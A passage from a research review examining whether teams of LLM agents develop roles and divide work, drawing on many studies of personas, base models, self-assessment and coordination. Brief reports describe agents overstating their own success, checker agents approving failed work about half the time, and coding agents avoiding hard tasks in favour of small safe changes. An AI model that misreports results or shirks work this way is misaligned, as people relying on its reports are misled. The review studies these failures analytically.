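| Recording and live partners | Equally strong division of labor | Agents need information about others, but not a response from them |
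| Recording and live partners | Much stronger division with live partners | Agents adjust to each other |
| Models rotated over personas | The job follows the model, or the persona | That feature decides who does what |
| Names or turn order permuted | The job follows the name, or the position | An arbitrary difference breaks the tie |
| Agent moved, with its notes, to a group where its job is taken | It keeps its old job | Its own history holds it in the role |
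| Agent moved, with its notes, to a group where its job is taken | It takes the vacant job | The needs of the group determine the role |

More than one of these can be true. A persona might make an agent likely to farm, while its live partners might determine whether it does. The agent would then farm when alone but switch roles when it joined a group with an agent more inclined to farm. Detecting this would require both testing the agent alone and moving it into such a group.

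If each group counts as one observation and each kind of run is repeated five times, the smallest possible p-value when comparing two kinds is 2/252, or about 0.008. So 80 runs could be enough to detect a large and consistent difference. These runs needn't be expensive if the agents only chat. El Kandoussi's 208 runs cost about $300, two thirds of which paid for the judges. Runs in which agents act in a game for hours would cost far more.

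### What researchers have tried so far

No published study appears to have run the whole design and measured completed tasks, but several have run parts of it and measured other outcomes.

#### Personas and base models

Riedl held the base model fixed and varied the persona in a number-guessing game. Identical agents with a plain prompt didn't develop stable differences, although Riedl notes that human groups reliably solve the game by taking on complementary roles. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found a similar contrast between people and language models guessing numbers in groups. In large human groups, 19 percent of players kept the same guess throughout a game and let others adjust, but no language model did this in any group. Feedback on the group's result wasn't enough to turn identical agents into specialists in these games,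 but the agents got no information about what any particular partner was doing.

Personas don't reliably make agents diverge either. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), players scored by choosing differently from a partner they had no contact with. Fifty varied personas made the language models' choices more like people's, but the models still diverged significantly less well than people did. A persona can also matter less than the story around the task. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) tested ten personas in each of three stories. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how often agents read, talked or ran tests as the persona did. Within a single story, however, the choice of persona could move the success rate from 0 to 100 percent. Agents in a group with one goal all share the story, so it can limit which roles appear while personas influence who takes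 them. Running the full design in only one setting would therefore be risky.

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a small social network of 20 to 40 agents with personas taken from Moltbook accounts. They divided the agents among two, three or four base models, then reran the network with the models assigned to different personas, for 214 simulations in all. They measured how many comments each agent's posts attracted. With two models in the network, the base model explained 10.2 percent of the variance and the persona 8.6 percent. With four, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 percent, but the four-model networks always used the same four models, so the increase in the base model's share may partly reflect which models took part.

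The same persona received 23 percent fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than when it ran on gpt-oss-20b, the most popular model. The advantage of gpt-oss appeared in the first quarter of a run and tended to shrink slightly after that. This is more consistent with a fixed writing habit than with a position that the agent built up through interaction. However, a model whose posts attract comments need not prefer farming over mining, and comment counts don't show whether models differ in their suitability for particular tasks.

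#### Contact and recordings

Takata and colleagues gave ten agents the same base model and no personas, then let them interact. The agents started at random positions on a grid, and each received messages only from agents nearby. Agents in different positions therefore had different prompts and neighbors from the first step, which makes it hard to separate the effect of communication from the effect of position.

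The experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to comparing live partners with private writing. Private writing reproduced most of the shift in personality answers, but convergence in wording seemed to depend on having partners. Over the 30 rounds, the wording of the agents' beliefs about the budget converged within each of the two separate subgroups, but not when the agents wrote alone. Contact made agents more like their partners, whereas a division of labor requires them to differ. Contact may have a different effect when agents have distinct tasks to divide, but this result is a reason not to assume that interaction creates variety.

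*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) contains a partial version of the recording. Its agents interacted for ten real rounds. The researchers then wrote several alternative versions of the next five rounds and attached each one to every agent's own history, to compare how the same agent reacted to different events. They measured loyalty to the agent's group. If they measured the agent's tasks instead, the method would suit the question of vacancies well, because one version could have the farmer quit and another the guard.

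#### Swapping personas, memories and models

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the same world of 50 agents. The agents had personas, memories and three ways to send messages, but no goal. Pairs that formed lasting conversations in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as expected by chance, after allowing for how sociable each agent was. So some relationships came from fixed features of the agents, and others depended on the run.

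The researchers then exchanged personas or memories between agents. Across twenty pairs, either exchange moved the recipient's results on a set of personality tests about 60 percent of the way toward the donor's, though memory had a slightly larger effect. The two effects add up to more than 100 percent, so they must overlap, partly because an agent's persona influences the memories it writes. All twenty pairs included the same agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, and a milder donor might have had less influence. When Alisch and colleagues restarted a world after swapping two agents' memories and conversations, each behaved like the other from its next turn. If jobs work the same way, a farmer's notes would turn a miner into a farmer, but these agents had no common goal and so had no jobs to exchange.

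*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) kept the history and replaced the base model. When the small model Qwen3.5-4B took over work begun by the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B, its performance rose by about 35 percentage points. The gap between the two models was nearly 50 points when each worked from its own history. A new model can therefore inherit much of its predecessor's behavior through the history. So even if an agent keeps its role after a model swap, the choice of model may still have mattered, because the old model may have written the notes that keep the new one in that role.

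#### Names and turn order

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of the model by telling some agents the wrong model family. In one leader election, an agent that ran on Qwen but had been told it was Gemma expressed concern about a "Qwen coalition" and tried to recruit others into a GPT bloc. This is a single transcript, but it shows that agents can organize around labels that may be false. In a mixed group that displays real model names, an apparent effect of the base model could partly come from its name.

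Turn order is harder to vary by itself because changing it also changes what each agent has read, as do the protocols in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*. *When Order Matters* (2026) notes the same problem in debates, where every reply depends on earlier ones. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for three agents. Which agent spoke first affected the attitudes of all three in the early rounds, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. If roles followed the same pattern, turn order would affect who did what only at first. The effect on roles could instead last, because an agent that has already planted a field has a reason to keep farming.

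El Kandoussi shuffled the speaking order in 21 runs but doesn't report how similar the agents' profiles were. Responses to the crashed agent rose from about 0.6 per run in the basic series to 3.5 in the shuffled runs. The order determines which agent speaks right after the error notice, so shuffling may have changed which agent reacted. An agent's apparent tendency to step in for others could therefore be partly due to its place in the speaking order.

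## Do differences between base models decide who does which job?

El Kandoussi's mixed groups were less uniform than groups of copies, but their agents only talked about a project. When a mixed group has real work to divide, its agents could end up in different jobs for any of three reasons. Each model may follow its own habits, so that a particular model uses Twitter in any group it joins. Each agent may take the work it does best compared with the others. The strongest models may choose first and leave the rest to the weaker ones.

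Agents may divide work by ability, by habit, or by taking whatever jobs are left. All three can produce the same division of labor, so a record of who did what isn't enough to identify the cause. But the division reliably helps the group only if agents sort themselves by ability, because the other two may not match agents to the jobs they do best.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose agent A can make 6 posts or 3 images in an hour, and agent B can make 2 posts or 2 images. A is faster at both jobs, which economists call an absolute advantage. But A gives up two posts for each image it makes, while B gives up only one. B therefore has a comparative advantage in images, and A has one in posts.

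| How they spend the hour | Agent A | Agent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits its time evenly | 3 posts, 1.5 images | 1 post, 1 image | 4 posts, 2.5 images |
| Sorted by comparative advantage | 5 posts, 0.5 images | 2 images | 5 posts, 2.5 images |
| Sorted the wrong way round | 1 post, 2.5 images | 2 posts | 3 posts, 2.5 images |

Sorting by comparative advantage produces one more post than an even split, with the same number of images. If A has a habit of making images, or picks them first, the group does worse than with no division of labor.

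The example assumes that A's time is limited. If the designers can cheaply run a second copy of A, they may not need B. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated a job market and found that agents with the best reputations captured more of the work when agents could take many jobs at once. Work was spread more evenly when there were more types of job, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 for one type and 0.24 for 64.

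The example also assumes that B's work is slower than A's but just as good. If a weaker agent's work is poor, using it can cost more than it saves. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave a lead agent on a strong model, Sol, a team of workers on a much cheaper model, Luna. When the workers wrote code, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more. The workers were worth their cost only when they helped with planning.

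Still, real models can have abilities like A's and B's. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model and measured a task's difficulty by how long people needed to complete it. On coding tasks that took people up to six seconds, the smallest model's success rate was 92 percent of the largest model's. On tasks that took between 12.5 minutes and an hour, it was 17 percent of the largest model's. The largest model was better throughout, but the smallest had a comparative advantage in easy tasks and cost about a seventh as much per token.

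The researchers then had each model submit a short plan for every task. A scoring rule weighed each plan's estimated value, based partly on ratings by other models, against its cost, and the model with the best-scoring plan did the task. This reduced the use of the largest model by 52 percent and costs by 35 percent, and the models together solved slightly more tasks than the largest model did alone. But the researchers designed the rule, so the result shows how much it helps to match models to tasks well, not whether agents would learn to do this themselves.

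### Do models know which tasks suit them?

Without such a rule, agents have to know their own abilities and each other's. They don't need exact figures, because comparative advantage depends on ratios. If A believes it can make 12 posts or 6 images an hour, it overestimates both rates by a factor of two but still knows that an image takes as long as two posts. Overconfidence across all tasks therefore does less harm than not knowing which tasks one does relatively well.

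Researchers often measure that knowledge with AUROC, the probability that a model forecasts a higher chance of success for a task it can solve than for one it can't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short coding tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. In another experiment, models were offered nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning a dollar for a success and losing a dollar for a failure. Each task had a 50 percent chance of being one the model could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior over the nine contracts, but by the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half,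 and its profits rose. Claude's AUROC didn't improve, however, so it had learned to decline more work without getting better at identifying the tasks it would fail. In a team, an agent like this would leave more work for the others, but not necessarily the work they do better.

Later models had similar trouble with longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 software tasks. The models solved 35, 22 and 27 percent of them, respectively. Before any work began, Gemini's average forecast of its chance of success was 99 percent, and the three models' AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. The models' agreement is an even bigger problem for a mixed team. All three predicted the same outcome on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.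 If every agent expects to succeed at the same tasks, the team can't use their forecasts to decide who should take which.

Weak models may also overestimate themselves more than strong ones do. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared the large model GLM-5.2 with two small models on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 solved 73 percent of tasks and overestimated its success by 13 percentage points. The small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 42 percent and overestimated by 38 points. Their forecasts therefore differed by only about 6 points, although their actual success rates differed by 31. On one task, both models predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

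In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, where agents could choose to sit out, the weaker models sat out too often and left parts of the work undone. Weak models therefore don't always take on too much in a group, even when tests show them to be overconfident.

Experience during a task somewhat improves agents' forecasts of their own success. The eight models in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which had to act in a physical or simulated environment, forecast near-complete success before they started, then lowered their forecasts as they worked, though usually not enough. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar drop in confidence, but it was about as large on tasks the models went on to solve as on those they failed. Training appears to help more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), it raised the AUROC of an agent's forecasts at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

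### Can agents judge each other?

An agent may have no special insight into its own abilities. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behavior and asked them to predict how they would behave on other tests. The correlation between prediction and behavior averaged 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models' behavior better, with a correlation of 0.28. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models were not consistently better at predicting whether their own answers were correct than whether another model's were. Agents with a good record of past work might therefore learn each other's strengths about as well as their own, but a new team has no such record.

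Judging a teammate's finished work is difficult too. Suvarna and colleagues showed models 32 attempts at each task by Qwen3.5-9B and asked them to pick the one most likely to have worked. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt 65 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a random pick and 85 percent for a perfect judge. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one agent planned a software task, another carried it out and a third checked the result. When the checkers gave a verdict on failed work, they approved it 49 percent of the time.

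A team may also know which agent is best and not act on it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one exercise, the agents ranked survival gear after a fire on a yacht, and one of them had expert information. In two of three such exercises, telling the team which agent was the expert made little difference. The other agents tended to look for a compromise instead of deferring to the expert. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams have more trouble using expertise than identifying it.

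Their results on standard test questions make that conclusion less convincing. The teams in those tests combined different models, and the expert on each question was the model that did best on it. On three of the five benchmarks, telling the teams who the expert was closed more than half of the gap to perfect use of expertise. On the mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 63 to 75 percent, compared with the 79 percent they would have scored by always following an agent with the right answer. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but not knowing whom to follow seems to have been a large part of the problem.

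### Does it help if the job title fits the model?

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) separated a model's specialty from its job title in networks of 48 agents. They used a general-purpose Llama model and 14 specialist versions that developers had trained further in fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. Each agent judged whether a medical statement was correct, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma." It then read a summary of its neighbors' judgments and job titles and judged the statement again, repeating this for ten rounds.

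The researchers compared four kinds of network and measured agreement as the share of agents that held the most common judgment:

| Base models | Job titles | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose | All the same | −0.01 |
| All general-purpose | Random | +0.03 to +0.04 |
| General-purpose and specialist | Random | +0.17 to +0.19 |
| General-purpose and specialist | Matched to the specialty | No detectable difference from random titles |

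Each row changes one feature of the row above it. Random titles made agents revise their judgments more, but didn't significantly affect how far the network moved toward agreement. Adding specialist models had a large effect, partly because these networks started with only about 70 percent agreement and had more room to rise. Matching the titles to the models made no detectable difference.

The last comparison isolates the effect of matching a model's title to its training. But all 20 statements were medical, so it hardly mattered whether the model that called itself a mathematician had been trained on mathematics. The agents also had no tasks to divide, so the experiment shows how beliefs spread rather than how agents divide work. A fitting title could still matter in a team where agents use titles to decide whom to ask for help.

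### Which model takes which task?

A few experiments have let different models compete for work. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents traded tasks such as data analysis and document editing. There was one agent for each combination of five models and five skill packages, such as coding or web work. Agents couldn't do their own tasks, so they had to hire others, and they could bid for others' tasks. Nobody told an agent to be mainly an employer or a contractor, but over 24 rounds some model families came to do more tasks than they posted, while others came to do fewer.

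It isn't clear that the contractors were better at the work. A model that bids low can win contracts without being good at the task. Contractors also didn't do the work themselves. Each wrote a plan and hired a temporary worker, choosing which model the worker ran on. A model family's success as a contractor therefore reflects its bidding and planning more than its skill at the task. Liu and colleagues also measured roles by how many tasks an agent posted and did, which doesn't show whether different models took different kinds of task.

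Trade between model families in the market also fell sharply when agents could see which family a trading partner belonged to. That would make it harder for work to reach the model best suited to it.

In the job market that Chiu and colleagues simulated, models behaved quite differently even though their real ability at the tasks played no part. Eight models competed for 100 rounds, and in each round an agent could either bid for jobs or train. In the main experiments, a program generated the quality of an agent's work from a numerical skill score. GPT-OSS-120B's winning bids averaged 55 percent of the client's budget, the lowest of any model, and it took the largest share of the market. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13 percent of rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick never trained. These differences come from strategy, though bidding well is itself an ability. When agents were prompted to compare their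 reputation with how competitive they really were, their average market share rose from 10 to 15 percent.

In other experiments, researchers assign the jobs and measure how much the assignment matters. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to planning, executing and checking, and ran each team three times on 25 tasks. Teams with Anthropic's model as executor passed about 3 percentage points more of their runs than the others, but the ranking of the 27 teams changed a lot between repeats. One mixed team passed 20 of its 75 runs (26.7 percent), while an all-Anthropic team that cost almost twice as much passed 17 (22.7 percent).

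The assignment mattered more in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), where teams played a game with roles such as warrior and miner. Rotating the same three models through the roles raised a team's coordination score from 5.0 to 8.6 percent. But when each of those models played with copies of itself, the average was 11.9 percent, so a mixed team may lose more from poor coordination than it gains from a better assignment.

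None of these experiments separates what a model does well from what it tends to do. The AI Village doesn't either, since o3 changed jobs between campaigns but the goal and its teammates changed too. Changing an agent's abilities while keeping its model could separate them. Suppose a limit on A's social media account cuts its output from 6 posts an hour to 2, while it can still make 3 images an hour. A now gives up two thirds of a post for each image it makes, while B still gives up a whole post, so the two agents should swap jobs. If A notices the limit and keeps posting anyway, habit is the better explanation.

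To find out whether B just takes what A leaves, researchers could move it to a team where another agent already makes the images.

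## Does it matter what agents can see of one another's work?

An agent can take a job that others have left open only if it can find out which jobs they have taken. In *Project Sid*, agents without the social awareness module didn't develop varied roles, but the module provided several kinds of information, so this result doesn't show which kind mattered. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, by Victoria Dochkina, describes more specifically what agents could see and when. In its experiment, groups of agents wrote solutions to business problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system, under different rules for choosing roles.

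### Four ways to choose a role

| Rule | What happens | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent reads the task and gives each of the others a role. They then work at the same time. | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order. Each reads all the finished work so far, chooses a role or sits out, and adds its part. | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce the role they intend to take. They read the announcements, then make their final choices at the same time. | 0.510 |
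| Shared | All agents read which roles the group took on earlier tasks, then choose at the same time. | 0.503 |

The scores come from a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Another language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so a score can range from 0.25 to 1. On the 1-to-4 scale, solutions averaged 2.9 points per criterion when agents worked in turn and 2.0 when they chose roles knowing only past roles.

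Dochkina's explanation is that agents who choose at the same time duplicate roles because they can't see each other's current choices. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many roles were duplicated under each rule. Agents that worked in turn also saw the finished work of earlier agents, not just their roles. The eighth agent read seven contributions and could correct or extend them, which might improve the solution even if the agents didn't divide the work.

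Two more conditions would help separate these explanations. In one, agents would take turns but see only the names of the roles already chosen. In the other, a single agent would make eight passes over its own work. If the single agent did as well as the group, the gain would come from revision rather than division of labor.

### Why simultaneous choices collide

Suppose four identical agents have to cover four jobs, and each picks one at random without seeing the others' picks. There are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely combinations, and in 4! = 24 of them every agent has a different job. The group therefore covers all four jobs about 9 percent of the time (24/256) and leaves an average of 1.27 jobs undone.

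If the agents choose in turn and see the earlier picks, they can always cover all four jobs, because each agent can take one that is still free. But they also need a reason to take different jobs, and the mathematics teams in *Beyond Division of Labor* had none.

Under the limit that Yuan and colleagues calculated, identical agents choosing simultaneously have at most a 9 percent chance of covering all four jobs. A shared preference for one job lowers that chance. If each agent picks farming 70 percent of the time and each of the other three jobs 10 percent of the time, it falls to 1.7 percent.

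Language models often favor the same option. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop".

Announcing intentions can help, but one round may not be enough. Suppose the four agents first announce random picks. An agent with a job to itself keeps it, and the rest draw again from the jobs that are still contested or empty. The probability of covering all four jobs rises from 9 percent with no announcements to 43 percent with one round and 84 percent with three. Identical agents may do much worse, because they may not draw at random. If two agents announce that they will handle security, and both notice that nobody is handling costs, both may switch to costs. That could explain why Dochkina's agents scored almost the same with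 announcements as without them.

A test with clearer outcomes supports this. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, a classic computing puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. The researchers counted a run as deadlocked if the agents got stuck in this way or ran out of time before everyone had eaten enough.

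| Agents | Deadlocked, acting at once | Deadlocked, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

When the agents acted at once, random choice had the lowest deadlock rate, although with 20 to 30 runs per row the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Taking turns gives agents a chance to respond to each other, and it solved the problem for three of the five models. In the runs that failed, the Claude agents spent about 36 percent of their actions waiting and often ran out of time.

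Hasan and BusiReddyGari then let Gemini agents exchange messages before acting simultaneously. One round of messages left the deadlock rate at 87 percent, while three rounds reduced it to 0. Showing the agents the last three or five steps, without messages, made no detectable difference. Dochkina's agents also did poorly when they could see only past roles. A history, like a label, breaks a tie only if the agents have a rule for using it, such as repeating their last job.

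The philosophers all do the same job, so this experiment tests how they share forks, not how they specialize. It does show that agents can keep colliding even when they have information about each other, if they all respond to it in the same way at the same time.

### Do new role names mean new work?

Dochkina's agents used thousands of role names and rarely kept the same one for the next task. When they chose freely, their Role Stability Index was near zero. In one set of ten tasks, 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 made at most 160 choices and used 115 different names.

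The agents' work may have changed less than their role names. An agent that always looks for risks might call itself a security reviewer on one task and a migration risk analyst on the next. Dochkina doesn't give a formula for the index, but if the index compares names literally, it would count this as a change of role.

An agent's place in the order could also give it a lasting role that the names hide. The first agent has nothing to build on, so it might usually write the plan, while the last might usually fill gaps. To check, someone who couldn't see the names or the order could sort the contributions into a few kinds, such as planning, technical analysis and costing. If an agent's position predicted the kind of work it did, the group would have more stable roles than the index suggests.

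The index was much higher in a different set of experiments, at 0.750 with 4 agents and 0.906 with 64. Each agent in those experiments had a skill profile that changed over time, and the system assigned subtasks according to competence, so an agent that gained skill in one area would presumably get more work there. The roles were stable, but they don't meet the definition of spontaneous because the system assigned the work.

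It is less clear whether free choice meets that definition. Dochkina's set-up required agents to take a role but let each agent choose which one. The choice was therefore partly spontaneous, but it doesn't amount to specialization without evidence that agents kept doing the same kind of work. Dochkina sees the lack of fixed roles as an advantage, arguing that a language model loses nothing by switching.

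Agents that could see finished work also sometimes decided they had nothing to add. Claude agents sat out 8.6 percent of the time. In a run that Dochkina calls representative, 38 of the 60 agents that didn't contribute had chosen not to, although a figure caption gives the voluntary share as 38 percent.

### Does free choice suit only some models?

Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organizing themselves. The evidence is a comparison of two models in groups of eight, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free choice than with fixed roles and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did worse. But in groups of 16, both models did better when agents chose their roles in turn than when a coordinator assigned them:

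| Model | Free choice | Fixed roles | Chosen in turn | Assigned by coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| GLM-5 | 0.519 | 0.574 | 0.800 | 0.713 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | not reported | not reported | 0.829 | 0.738 |

The groups of 8 and 16 agents differed in other ways too, so only scores from groups of the same size are comparable. Even so, GLM-5's results don't fit a simple rule that weaker models need someone else to assign their roles. GLM-5 agents may choose roles well only when they can see finished work. Dochkina doesn't specify what agents could see in the free-choice runs, so the experiment can't confirm or rule this out.

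The reversal is also small. Claude's gain of 0.02 is about a third of a point on the judge's 16-point total, and GLM-5's loss is about nine tenths of a point. Dochkina reports no significance test for either. Dochkina suggests the reversal occurs partly because stronger models are better at recognizing when to sit out, and GLM-5 agents sat out only 0.8 percent of the time. But Dochkina also attributes poor results below the threshold to agents sitting out too often, which GLM-5 agents did not do.

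All the quality scores depend on language-model judges, which Dochkina acknowledges may prefer longer answers. This could favor agents that work in turn, if building on earlier contributions makes the solution longer. The tasks were synthetic, and the hardest had no single correct answer. The larger tests with stronger models compared choosing in turn only against using a coordinator, so the poor scores for simultaneous choice come from GPT-4.1-mini alone.

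### Coding teams without assigned roles

Software is a useful check on these results because tests can show whether a program works. Engineers also want many agents to work in parallel, since running hundreds of them one at a time would take far too long.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, first tried agents with equal status. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes how each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To prevent duplicate claims, agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they often held the lock too long or failed to release it. According to Lin's follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, 20 agents got as much done as one to three would have.

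Removing the locks didn't solve the problem. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Although they could see what the others were working on, none took responsibility for the whole project or adopted a role such as lead designer.

Lin's team then assigned the roles. Planners divided up the project and created tasks, and workers carried them out. In the version the team settled on, workers knew nothing about the larger system and didn't communicate with each other. Most agents therefore saw less of the others' work than before, while the planners received a report on each completed task. Lin notes that the result resembles a human software team and suggests the resemblance is "emergent behavior", but people had designed the structure and revised it several times.

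In July 2026, Lin reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that planners unaware of each other duplicated work. One run, rebuilding the database program SQLite, produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language. Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept undoing each other's changes to the same files. Cursor had planners record design decisions in shared documents and made sure that no two were responsible for the same decision. The new system had far fewer conflicts, but it differed from the old one in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the shared documents helped.

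Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had more success without a coordinator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a small lock file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. Each task had its own lock file, which may be why the agents didn't all wait for one file, as Cursor's had.

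This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by changing what each agent saw. A new test compiled most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random part with Claude's, so different agents ran into different bugs.

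The agents divided tasks but showed little sign of specializing. Carlini writes that they usually took the "next most obvious" problem, and each session started with no memory of the last one. The lasting specialties came from Carlini, who assigned one agent to remove duplicate code, another to handle documentation, and others to work on speed and design.

Seeing each other's results can even make agents more alike. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a machine-learning problem and share their findings on a forum. They sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and measured how evenly the agents were spread across them. Without suggested directions, the agents quickly converged on a few families. Agents that were each given a different starting direction stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a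 better final score.

These directions were only loose suggestions. Anthropic's account of the experiment gives as examples using tools that examine a model's inner workings and changing how much weight each piece of training data gets. Apparently a small difference in starting directions can do more to keep agents on different approaches than a forum where they can read about each other's work. However, Wen and colleagues ran only one team under each condition, and every team had a forum, so the forum may not have caused the convergence. Agents that are all aiming for a high score also have a good reason to copy a method that works.

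Assigned roles made little difference when Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours. Some groups were told only to form teams and work together. Others got a list of the kinds of team to form, such as programmers and play testers, or an agent that acted as chief executive. The games were bad in every case. Agents on two of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, mostly avoided conflicts by each working on their own files, but they may all have been doing the same kind of work.

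The clearest claim that roles arose without assignment comes from another Anthropic experiment. Forty-five agents with identical prompts and a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. According to Anthropic, they built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while separate agents that were told where to look found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. About half of the group's finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and inside those areas the two approaches were about equally efficient. Anthropic doesn't report how many agents specialized or for how long. It also didn't run the same group without the forum, so the agents may have specialized because of what they read there or because each kept looking for the kind of flaw it had already found.

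## How do memory and early chance events fix an agent's role?

Memory can turn a chance difference between agents into a lasting role, because an agent whose notes describe one task becomes more likely to choose that task again. Other agents can strengthen this feedback loop if they notice what the agent does, bring it more of that work and leave the work to it. The instruction in *Project Sid* to keep the current subgoal created a cruder version of the same loop.

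### Reinforced choice

A simple model called reinforced choice shows how much a few early accidents can matter. Suppose an agent has done two tasks $n_1$ and $n_2$ times. It picks task 1 next with probability

$$P(1) = \frac{(1+n_1)^g}{(1+n_1)^g + (1+n_2)^g}$$

The exponent $g$ sets how strongly the past counts. The agent's first choice is a coin toss, because both counts are 0. If it then happens to do task 1 three times in a row, the probability of a fourth time depends on $g$, and so does what happens in the long run:

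| $g$ | Probability after three out of three | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Equal time on both tasks |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Drifts back to equal time |
| 1 | 0.80 | Settles at a random split |
| 2 | 0.94 | Only one task |

At $g = 1$, the agent develops a lasting preference, but all splits between the tasks are equally likely. Specialization is therefore weak, with agents spending an average of 75 percent of their time on their favorite task and only one in five spending 90 percent or more.

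When $g$ is above 1, every agent eventually stops doing one of the tasks for good. At $g = 2$, 54 percent of agents never try a second task. Among agents whose first three turns all went to the same task, 76 percent never do the other.

Early turns have the most influence because they change the counts by the largest proportion. At $g = 1$, the first turn raises the probability of repeating that task from 0.50 to 0.67. After 100 turns split evenly, one more turn raises it only from 0.50 to 0.505.

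### When does an accident become permanent?

In the model, a chance early choice can fix an agent's role permanently only if $g$ is above 1 and the agent never forgets. Suppose $g$ is 2 but the agent remembers only its last three turns, all of them farming. It has a 1 in 17 chance of doing something else each turn, so on average it will farm for about 17 turns before it tries another task. If it remembers ten turns of farming, the chance falls to 1 in 122. A longer memory also makes the agent more likely to return to its role after doing something else. After one turn of mining, an agent with a three-turn memory returns to farming with probability 0.69, compared with 0.96 for an agent with a ten-turn memory.

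Real agents often replace old memory entries with a summary. If an agent shortens a hundred entries to "I am the village farmer", the summary preserves the effect of its early turns, and the agent could keep that role after losing the record of how it began.

Memory alone doesn't reliably divide the work, though. If two agents each follow the model with $g = 2$ and ignore one another, they end up in the same job half the time.

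### Habit or preference?

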